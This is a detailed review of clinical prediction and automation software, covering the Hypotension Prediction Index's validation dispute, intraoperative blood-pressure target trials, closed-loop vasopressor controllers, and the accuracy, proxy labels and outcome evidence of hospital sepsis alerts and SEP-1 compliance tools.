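The Hypotension Prediction Index is software from Edwards Lifesciences, a maker of monitoring equipment. It analyses the shape of the arterial pressure wave and displays a number from 0 to 100. A higher number means a greater chance that MAP will soon drop below 65 mmHg for at least a minute.

The developers reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.95 for predictions five minutes ahead. AUC is the probability that the index scores a randomly chosen moment before an episode of low pressure higher than a randomly chosen moment with no such episode, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, thought the published results were too good to be true. At one alarm setting, the index appeared to catch more than 60% of episodes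 with almost no false alarms.

They traced this to how the developers had chosen their data. An "event" was any moment 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode of low pressure, whatever the pressure was at that moment. A "non-event" was the midpoint of a half-hour in which MAP stayed above 75 mmHg. Suppose 1,000 patients have a MAP of 70, and 200 of them drop below 65 five minutes later. Those 200 enter the data as events, but the other 800 can't enter as non-events because their pressure is not above 75. In the training data, a MAP of 70 is therefore always followed by low pressure, although the true rate is 20%. A model trained on such data will learn mostly from the current MAP, because every reading below 75 mmHg is labelled an event and other features of the wave can't improve the prediction.

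Edwards keeps the formula secret, so Enevoldsen and Vistisen could not check this directly. Later measurements fit their account. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* cites a study of 100 surgical patients in which the index and the simultaneous MAP had a rank correlation of 0.99. Sorting the readings by MAP gave almost exactly the reverse of sorting them by the index.

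Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), a group that included Edwards employees and paid consultants, replied in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*. They analysed 4.2 million measurements from 2,022 patients. They took almost every moment, rather than selected events and non-events, and checked whether low pressure followed. The AUC at five minutes fell only from 0.957 to 0.923, and they concluded that the index is highly useful.

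They were right that the index predicts low pressure, but their own figures support the critics' other claim. Current MAP alone did at least as well as the index at five minutes (where its AUC was 0.932), 10 minutes and 15 minutes. An earlier study led by Davies had found an advantage for the index (0.926 to 0.807), but the larger analysis did not. MAP accounted for 77% of the variation in the index, and the remaining 23% didn't improve the predictions. An ordinary alarm set somewhat above 65 mmHg would probably give much the same warning. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, maintain that the index has never been soundly validated.

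### Care guided by the index

A warning can still be useful if it makes staff act sooner. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* reports a trial of 99 patients in which staff started treatment when the index reached 85. The shortfall below 65 mmHg, averaged over the whole operation, was 0.16 mmHg with the index and 0.50 mmHg without it. For a 200-minute operation, that is equivalent to about 6 minutes at 60 mmHg with the index and 20 minutes without it. Patients in the index group also had more high blood pressure and received more phenylephrine, another vasopressor.

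Maheshwari and colleagues found no reduction in low blood pressure among 214 patients. According to *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*, anaesthetists often didn't act on the alerts, possibly because the alerts came too late or the treatment instructions were too complicated.

*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, which covered 917 patients at 28 hospitals that had experience with the system. When the index passed 80, staff used readings of blood flow and vessel resistance to choose between fluid, a vasopressor and a drug to strengthen the heartbeat. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of patients managed with the index and 7.0% of those given standard care. Five patients died in the index group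 and four in the standard-care group, and the median hospital stay was six days in both.

The kidney result is compatible with anything from 46% fewer injuries to 49% more. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues also did not record pressures during the operations or how often staff followed the protocol. Using the index may have failed to reduce episodes of low pressure, or may have reduced them without helping the kidneys. Trials that randomised the pressure target itself can help distinguish between these explanations.

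### Does less time at low pressure help surgical patients?

*Individualized versus conventional intraoperative blood pressure management among major non-cardiac surgery patients* (Alshammari, Ali and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 10 minutes or more below 60 mmHg was associated with a 60% higher risk of kidney injury and a 30% higher risk of heart injury. These observational figures are open to confounding, since blood loss and weak hearts cause both low pressure and organ damage.

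BP-CARES, a Chinese trial, tested this most directly. *Intensive vs Conventional Intraoperative Blood Pressure Management on Cardiovascular Events* (2025) reports that a target of at least 80 mmHg cut the median time below 65 mmHg from eight minutes to one but did not reduce cardiovascular complications or deaths. Two other large trials published in 2025 compared usual care with targets chosen for each patient. IMPROVE-multi, in Germany, based the target on the patient's own average pressure at night. PRETREAT, the Dutch trial that Veelo reported in *Proactive vs Reactive Treatment of Hypotension During Surgery*, set it at 70, 80 or 90 mmHg depending on the patient's risk of low pressure. HISTAP, an Italian trial published in June 2026, enrolled only patients aged 60 or more with treated hypertension and at least one other risk factor.

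| Trial | Patients | Main outcome | Higher or individual target | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BP-CARES | 1,477 | Cardiovascular complication or death, 30 days | 14.5% | 13.6% |
| IMPROVE-multi | 1,134 | Kidney or heart injury, cardiac arrest or death, 7 days | 33.5% | 30.5% |
| PRETREAT | 3,247 | Disability score at 6 months (0 to 100, lower is better) | 17.7 | 18.2 |
| HISTAP | 630 | Major organ dysfunction within 7 days, or death within 30 | 38.1% | 48.9% |

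PRETREAT's result is the most precise. Its investigators had decided beforehand that a difference of 5 points would matter to patients, and the data rule out a benefit larger than 1.9 points. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) quotes an editorial on IMPROVE-multi and PRETREAT that concluded that the "higher is better" assumption needs re-examination.

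HISTAP is the main evidence that a higher blood-pressure target can help patients. Cecconi, Cortegiani and colleagues (2026), in *HIgh versus STAndard blood Pressure target in hypertensive high-risk patients*, compared targets of at least 80 and at least 65 mmHg, and the higher target prevented organ dysfunction or death in about one patient in nine. Most of the difference came from kidney injury, which occurred in 23.5% of patients with the higher target and 33.7% with the lower. SEPSISPAM had found a similar kidney benefit in a subgroup of septic shock patients with chronic hypertension, and HISTAP makes that result harder to dismiss as chance.

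But the benefit was limited to milder kidney injuries. Critical Care Reviews' *HISTAP trial* reports four severe kidney injuries in each group. In the higher-target group, eight patients died and 14 had heart injury, compared with six and 10 in the lower-target group. HISTAP defined kidney injury by creatinine and urine output, which are proxies when the change is small, and it did not establish whether patients' kidneys were better in the long run. The higher-target group also received more blood transfusions, so blood pressure may not fully explain the benefit.

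HISTAP also provides little evidence about time below 65 mmHg. Its lower-target group averaged 77 mmHg and its higher-target group 88, so it mainly compared two pressures above the usual threshold. More than half the patients in IMPROVE-multi took blood-pressure drugs, and individual targets didn't help overall. EE+ POEM Archive's *No difference in major vascular complications with different blood pressure strategies* (2026) reports a similar result for POISE-3, whose patients took such drugs long term, though vascular complications are a different outcome from mild kidney injury.

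Pooled results mostly agree with the trials that found no benefit. ReachMD's *Higher Intraoperative Blood Pressure Targets in Noncardiac Surgery* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 15 randomised trials, reported shortly before HISTAP, in which higher targets did not reduce kidney injury, heart injury or deaths. Delirium was less common, but the evidence was inconclusive. Alshammari and colleagues pooled nine trials and also found less delirium and no clear effect on kidneys or survival. However, they counted the conventional group of BP-CARES as the "individualised" one, presumably because its target depended partly on each patient's usual pressure, so their figures are a poor test of higher pressure.

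Less time below the threshold has not led to fewer deaths or heart injuries, though a higher target may prevent mild or moderate kidney injury in some older people with hypertension. GUARDIAN, a trial of a target of at least 85 mmHg, should give a firmer answer. BiotechHunter's *The GUARDIAN Trial* lists a planned 6,254 patients, with data collection for the main outcome due to finish on 31 December 2026. Until then, extra time in range is not good evidence that a controller helps patients.

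### A steady pressure in a patient who is getting worse

A controller can meet its set point perfectly while the patient deteriorates. The table applies the earlier equation for MAP to an invented patient who is bleeding slowly inside the abdomen, with a set point of 70 mmHg:

| | Output (L/min) | Resistance | Venous pressure | MAP | Norepinephrine (µg/kg/min) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
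| Start | 5.0 | 12.4 | 8 | 70 | 0.05 |
| One hour | 4.0 | 16.0 | 6 | 70 | 0.12 |
| Two hours | 3.2 | 20.6 | 4 | 70 | 0.30 |
| Three hours, drug at its limit | 2.5 | 20.6 | 3 | 54 | 0.30 |

For two hours the pressure doesn't change, although the patient has lost more than a third of their blood flow. Then the pump reaches its maximum and MAP drops by 16 mmHg. The second term of the control formula makes the controller accurate, but it also keeps raising the dose as the bleeding continues. A worsening infection could look similar, except that the drug would be making up for vessels that keep losing tone.

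The Hypotension Prediction Index might not help here. To the extent that it follows the current mean arterial pressure, it would stay steady while the controller held that pressure steady.

The claim that controllers pose this danger rests on reasoning, without documented cases. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues describe no case in the six trials, but those trials were poorly suited to finding one. Most observed patients for two to four hours or for a single operation, and only 106 patients had a controller. Even if none had deteriorated unnoticed, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. There is better evidence that the drug itself can mask a problem. In the experiment with fluid around the lungs, norepinephrine restored the pressure while the fluid remained.

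A nurse who turns up the infusion by hand can hide bleeding in the same way, but has to come to the bedside for each increase, and by the third may wonder why the patient needs so much. A controller makes those visits unnecessary, but it also records every change in dose, so software could detect the trend more reliably than a busy nurse.

### Safeguards and the case for controllers

The simplest safeguard is an alarm on the dose. In the example, an alarm at twice the starting dose would have sounded within the first hour, long before the pressure fell. A hard limit on the infusion rate is less useful because it gives no warning until the controller reaches it. None of the six trials compared a controller that had such an alarm or limit with one that didn't, so the argument for both rests on physiology and common sense.

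Measuring blood flow would reveal the problem more directly. Veeva's *Control mean arterial pressure in the intensive care unit*, a trial registration, describes a design in which staff give fluid to keep the volume of blood per heartbeat normal while the controller holds MAP between 80 and 90 mmHg. The best evidence for tracking flow comes from a German trial of 188 patients, included in a review by Alshammari and colleagues. Staff kept each patient's cardiac index at its level before surgery, and major complications fell significantly. One patient died in that group and five in the other. The trial was small, took place at a single hospital, and used flow as a target, not as a check on a machine. The much larger trial of the Hypotension Prediction Index also used flow readings to choose treatment, and found no benefit.

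Handing control back to a clinician works only if someone responds. Anaesthetists in Maheshwari and colleagues' trial often didn't act on warnings even though they were in the room. An intensive care nurse with several patients may be slower to respond, especially after hours when the controller has needed no attention. A useful handover alarm would therefore need to show the reason, such as "dose doubled in an hour, pressure unchanged", and sound early enough for the clinician to look for bleeding.

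The case for controllers does not depend on higher targets. *Automated closed-loop versus manually controlled norepinephrine infusion* argues that adjusting a vasopressor by hand takes considerable time and attention away from other work. A controller also lowers the dose as readily as it raises it, which should reduce the overshoot seen in the septic shock trials. The controller does not choose the target. In the study described in Veeva's *Computer assisted vasopressor titration in critically ill patients*, the doctor in charge sets the target MAP for each patient and can lower it if the evidence changes.

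Controllers could also improve that evidence by reducing the overlap in pressures between groups, which Singer and Vincent criticised in the septic shock trials. A trial of a few thousand patients would test the target much better if controllers held one group at 65 mmHg and another at 75, with alarms on dose and flow in both.

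## Sepsis alerts and compliance tools in hospitals

The Hypotension Prediction Index warns of low blood pressure, which a monitor can measure. No single test shows that a patient has sepsis, and doctors often can't be sure while the illness is unfolding. Developers therefore train sepsis alerts to predict a proxy in hospital records, such as a billing code or an order for antibiotics. Hospitals then often judge the alert by a second proxy, the share of patients who got the SEP-1 treatments on time.

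### How an alert learns what sepsis is

Developers label records of past hospital stays as sepsis or not, with a time of onset, and train a program to detect patterns that tended to come before the labelled onset. COMPOSER, a neural network from the University of California San Diego, is typical. According to *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, it uses vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications to estimate the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. Staff get an alert when the estimated risk passes a threshold.

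The program can learn about sepsis only through the label. Billing codes are a poor label because hospitals differ in what they bill as sepsis. Most researchers prefer a definition called Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score. But a database can't contain a doctor's suspicion, so Wong, Currey and colleagues counted an infection as suspected if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics at about the same time (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They acknowledge that this leaves out patients with sepsis whom nobody treated. If an alert flags such a patient and staff ignore it, the alert counts as a false alarm.

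The label can also make an alert look more accurate than it is. Suppose the alert goes off for 100 patients whose organs are failing for some reason other than infection. If doctors take cultures and start antibiotics in ten of them as a precaution, those ten meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert appears to have been right about them.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the choice of label matters. They ran one model silently during 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and scored it against three definitions:

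| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Median hours from arrival to onset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 4.1 |
| SEP-1 criteria | Medicare's quality measure | 1.2% | 0.94 | 5.8 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 1.7 |

The model and the patients are the same in every row, so a vendor could truthfully advertise any of the three AUCs. A higher AUC can also come with less useful alerts. At the cut-offs that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition and 6.8% by the SEP-1 criteria, because fewer patients meet the SEP-1 criteria.

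### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-documented case of a wrong label comes from outside sepsis care, in a program that US health systems used to identify patients who needed extra care for complex illness. Its developers trained it on insurance claims to predict how much patients would cost. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system had spent less on their care. The program could predict cost accurately and still miss sick patients whose care had cost little.

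Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025), in *Burying the Lead*, cite this case and ask why developers choose such labels. They examined ten articles from 2023 and 2024 on decision-support tools that use the text of patient records. They used each article's stated clinical goal to work out what the tool should predict and who should supply the labels, then compared this with what the developers had used. Where the two didn't match, the developers had generally taken the label from whatever data they could get. The developers often knew that the resulting tool couldn't achieve its main goal, but justified further work by citing another goal and described what the tool did vaguely enough to hide the mismatch.

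Ten articles are too few to show how common this is, and Kernahan and colleagues could judge only what the developers had disclosed. But the account fits sepsis well. The ideal label for an alert would be something like "a patient who will do better if treated now". Hospital databases record codes and orders, but they have no column for that.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells record software to more than half of US hospitals, and in 2018 it added a sepsis model to that software. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic counted a stay as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. These labels left out sepsis that clinicians missed. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who tested the model, pointed out that it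 had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), the Michigan team's study, found that the model had an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that Epic disputed the study. The two sides had used different definitions of sepsis and of when it starts. Singh did not accuse Epic of a miscalculation, but he thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients.

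In later work at the same hospital, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, asked how much of the model's accuracy came after doctors had already acted. They scored 77,582 stays in three ways:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
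| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis and had ordered them. Researchers call this label leakage. It was a large problem here because in 85% of the sepsis cases, someone had ordered a culture, a lactate test, fluids or antibiotics before the patient met the criteria.

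Some of the drop would have happened with any model, since hospitals have less data on a patient before anyone suspects an infection. An order is also an imperfect sign of recognition, because doctors test lactate for other reasons. The 0.47 figure comes from one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside evaluations of the first model have ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

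### The updated model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It trains on Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes, and each hospital can tune it to its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Its AUC also fell much less than the old version's when counting only predictions made before doctors first ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture, and was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, it preceded that first order by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system.

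Most alerts were still wrong, as only 13% to 26% of flagged patients across the four systems had sepsis. To find one case that would begin within the next 12 hours, staff would have to look into 21 to 35 alerts. At the University of Michigan, 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis had sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of them, the model would find about 25, miss 16 and flag roughly 160 patients who didn't have it.

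A high AUC can also come from easy comparisons. In Dutta and colleagues' study of the same model, 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and a model can easily score someone with a sprained ankle as unlikely to have sepsis. Among patients whom the emergency department admitted, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It fell to the same level when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first lactate order.

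Wong and colleagues also had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site because those patients became septic in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the score without one. Staff could see the alerts, so some alerts may have prompted the orders that define sepsis. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests this effect was small, or at least no larger than under the old model.

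### Seven hours before onset

Even a sepsis model that predicted its label perfectly might alert clinicians too late. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95% range 5.3 to 8.8). By that standard, an alert four hours before the patient met the definition would have been three hours late.

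Clinicians reading a short case description have fewer distractions than those looking after a dozen patients, and they may suspect infection sooner because someone is asking about it. Doctors treating real patients were slower in Wong and colleagues' data, where the updated model was often ahead of the first order. The survey can't show whether treating seven hours earlier would have helped these patients, or how many uninfected patients would have received antibiotics under the same policy. It does show that "onset" in a database differs from when clinicians think treatment should start, although developers often treat the two as the same.

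### What changed when staff saw the alerts

These measures show how accurate an alert is, but to learn whether it helps patients, researchers have to compare patients whose staff saw it with patients whose staff didn't.

In a randomised trial published in 2019, a US teaching hospital tested automated sepsis alerts on 1,123 ward patients who met a set of written criteria for severe sepsis. For about half of them, the system sent a text message to a specialist nurse and, on medical wards, to the patient's doctors. For the rest, it recorded the alert silently. Within three hours, doctors had ordered new antibiotics for 35.0% of the patients with live alerts and 36.7% of the others. In the live-alert group, 6.2% died in hospital, compared with 6.8% of the others. About 61% of the alerts were correct, a far higher share than with Epic's models, but two thirds of the patients were already on antibiotics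 when the alert went off.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful reduction in deaths. The hospital had planned to include 3,000 patients, but its quality committee ended the randomisation early, before anyone knew whether the alert worked, so that every eligible patient could have it.

A more recent trial of a machine-learning alert had a similar result. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) describes how Scott and colleagues switched on a septic shock alert at different sites in random order. About 39% of patients got early treatment whether or not staff could see the alert, and the alert made no material difference to the time to antibiotics or to how many patients went into shock.

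The best evidence that alerts save lives comes from SCREEN, a trial at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia, reported in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested a simple alert based on a short form of the SOFA score. It first ran silently on all 45 wards, and every two months they made it visible on five more of them, in random order. After adjustment, patients on wards with a visible alert had a 15% lower risk of dying in hospital within 90 days.

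Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality* argues that the relative figure makes the result look more impressive than the absolute one does. On a ward where 3% of patients die, for example, a 15% reduction would save one patient in about 220, which would still be a worthwhile benefit from software. The trial's timing is a more serious concern. Covid-19 arrived during the trial, which ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and in this design most of the patients with a visible alert come from the later months. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the adjustment separated the alert's effect from everything else that changed. The trial also counted only deaths in hospital. Under SEP-1, deaths in hospital fell while discharges to hospice rose by about as much.

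### COMPOSER and its two results

San Diego's COMPOSER is the usual example of a deep-learning alert that improved survival. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, 2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments before and after COMPOSER went live in December 2022. The alert goes to the nurse, who decides whether to call a doctor. If a patient differs too much from those in the training data, the program returns "indeterminate" instead of a score, which reduces false alarms. Each nurse saw fewer than two alerts a month.

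Compliance with the hospital's sepsis bundle was 53.4% over the next five months, compared with an expected 48.4%. Mortality was 9.5%, compared with an expected 11.4%, which corresponds to 22 more survivors.

The expected figures come from a statistical model that projected earlier trends. Actual mortality was 10.3% before the alert and fell by 0.8 points from one period to the next. The other 1.1 points of the benefit come from a predicted rise that didn't happen. Mortality may well have been due to rise in winter, since the new period ran from December to April, but more than half the effect depends on that projection.

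Recorded cases also rose, from 7.2 septic patients a day before the alert to 7.9 after it, calculated from Boussina and colleagues' totals. Some of the extra cases may have been milder ones that lowered average mortality, which is also a concern with the New York figures. But winter infections could equally explain the increase, and the typical SOFA score and lactate were the same in both periods, which makes a large influx of mild cases less likely.

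The rise in compliance is unlikely to explain the estimated drop in deaths. In the large Medicare comparison by Townsend and colleagues, mortality was 5.7 percentage points lower among patients whose care complied with the bundle, after the first round of matching. Even if compliance caused that whole difference, providing compliant care to five more patients in every 100 would prevent about 0.3 deaths, much less than the 1.9 that Boussina and colleagues estimated. The share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose by only 1.8 percentage points. If COMPOSER did save 22 people, it probably did so in a way the bundle doesn't record, such as by getting a doctor to the bedside sooner.

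Compliance rose in both departments, but mortality fell significantly in only one, at a hospital that mainly serves poorer patients. The difference could be due to the smaller number of patients at each site, but a manager who looked only at compliance would have concluded that the alert had worked equally well in both places.

### Software that raises or grades the SEP-1 score

Other tools are designed specifically to raise the compliance score. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a system called Telesepsis, which was used in five emergency departments. Software monitored patient records, nurses guided staff through the bundle, and specialists advised remotely. SEP-1 compliance rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. By the same generous estimate from the Medicare data, that increase would prevent about 0.6 deaths per 100 patients,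 or seven among the 1,233 people with confirmed sepsis, which is too few for a study of that size to detect.

Reviewing charts for SEP-1 by hand involves 63 steps and can occupy several reviewers for months, according to UC San Diego Health's *Study* (2026). Its researchers had a language model read the charts instead, which takes seconds. The results go to the department's leaders and then to the doctors who treated the patient, often while the patient is still in hospital. Doctors who fell short of SEP-1 also receive advice on meeting it. The researchers tested this feedback in a randomised trial of all 66 senior physicians at two emergency departments from December 2024 to July 2025.

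Compliance improved, but UC San Diego Health reports no patient outcomes. The trial judged the feedback by the same measure the doctors were getting feedback on, so it can't distinguish better treatment from closer attention to whatever SEP-1 counts. A doctor who learns on the same day that antibiotics were late may well be faster with the next patient, but one who learns that a repeat lactate was missing will probably order more repeat lactates, which improves the score just as much. Boussina and two co-authors founded a company that received part of the study's funding.

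Automated grading could be useful even if no patient benefits directly. Human reviewers often disagree about when the clock started, and a program that applies one reading of the rules to every chart would at least make hospitals' scores comparable. It would also free staff for other work. The risk is that quick, inexpensive feedback makes a measure easier to optimise. Hospitals used to learn their SEP-1 results months later, too late to do much about any particular patient. With a grade available during the stay, staff can fix whatever is missing, whether a drug or a line in the notes.

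The 2026 review recommends designing future models to be "measurement-aware" and to improve SEP-1 performance. It also acknowledges that better process measures don't necessarily benefit patients, and recommends that hospitals track unnecessary antibiotics and fluid alongside compliance. Without that tracking, following the first recommendation would mean training models on a target whose link to survival is in doubt.

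### The case that faster recognition saves lives

Defenders of alerts start from the harm caused by delayed treatment. Dutta and colleagues cite the same figure as the New York analysis, 4% higher mortality for each hour of delay. Confounding may inflate this figure, but if it is accurate, treating everyone two hours sooner would save nearly one patient in 100 where 10% of patients die. At that rate, COMPOSER's estimated benefit would require treating every septic patient between four and five hours sooner.

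Several studies besides SCREEN support the defence. Boussina and colleagues cite a randomised trial of 142 patients in which a machine-learning alert reduced deaths and shortened stays. They also cite a study of another system, TREWS, in which mortality was lower when a clinician confirmed the alert, but patients were not randomised, and clinicians may confirm alerts most readily when the diagnosis is obvious. In England, *Digital innovation in healthcare* used the records of 718,000 patients and found that the odds of death were 5 to 12% lower after hospital groups introduced sepsis screening tools. After adjustment for existing trends, the improvement was significant in two of the three groups that introduced them.

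The most surprising support comes from a small randomised project at one hospital, where patients whose staff received alerts from Epic's first model had more days alive and out of hospital over the next 28 than patients whose staff did not. A model that is poor at distinguishing patients can still do some good if its alerts bring someone to the bedside who then acts. AUC is also a proxy, and a hospital that ranks alerts by it could reject one that helps. Accurate alerts can also fail to help, as in the 2019 trial, where fairly accurate alerts mostly reached doctors who already knew of the problem.

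Better scores have sometimes come with better survival, but nobody has shown that the better scores caused it. Most of the evidence is weaker than SCREEN's. Of the 22 studies of emergency department alerts in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, only one was a randomised trial.

### Whether these systems have harmed patients

There appears to be no documented case of a sepsis alert or compliance tool in use leaving patients worse off overall because it was optimized for a proxy. Kernahan and colleagues list the first Epic sepsis model among tools that put patients at risk, but the 2021 study behind that judgement measured missed cases and false alarms, not injuries. Doctors could still diagnose sepsis without the model, and no one has counted how many relied on the absence of an alert.

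The program that used health care costs to estimate medical need is the clearest documented case of harm from a deployed system's proxy. It directed extra care away from people who needed it more, which is itself a harm, although Obermeyer and colleagues did not trace particular deaths to it.

SCREEN provides the best evidence of side effects. Patients on wards with a visible alert had more emergency calls for cardiac arrest, more new dialysis and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics make more likely. Arabi and colleagues examined 11 secondary outcomes, so one or two of these differences could be due to chance. More patients may also have had dialysis because they lived long enough to need it. The extra bowel infections are harder to dismiss, because they would be expected if alerts led doctors to give more patients antibiotics on suspicion of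 sepsis, and researchers had already linked another electronic sepsis alert to the same infection.

Most evaluations could not have found this kind of harm. Boussina and colleagues followed only patients who had sepsis, and acknowledge that they did not examine the effects on those who turned out not to have it. At least three quarters of the people flagged by one of Epic's alerts do not have sepsis. An evaluation could follow everyone who triggered an alert and count antibiotic courses, bowel infections and fluid in the lungs as well as deaths. This would take little extra work, because the same records already contain most of these data.
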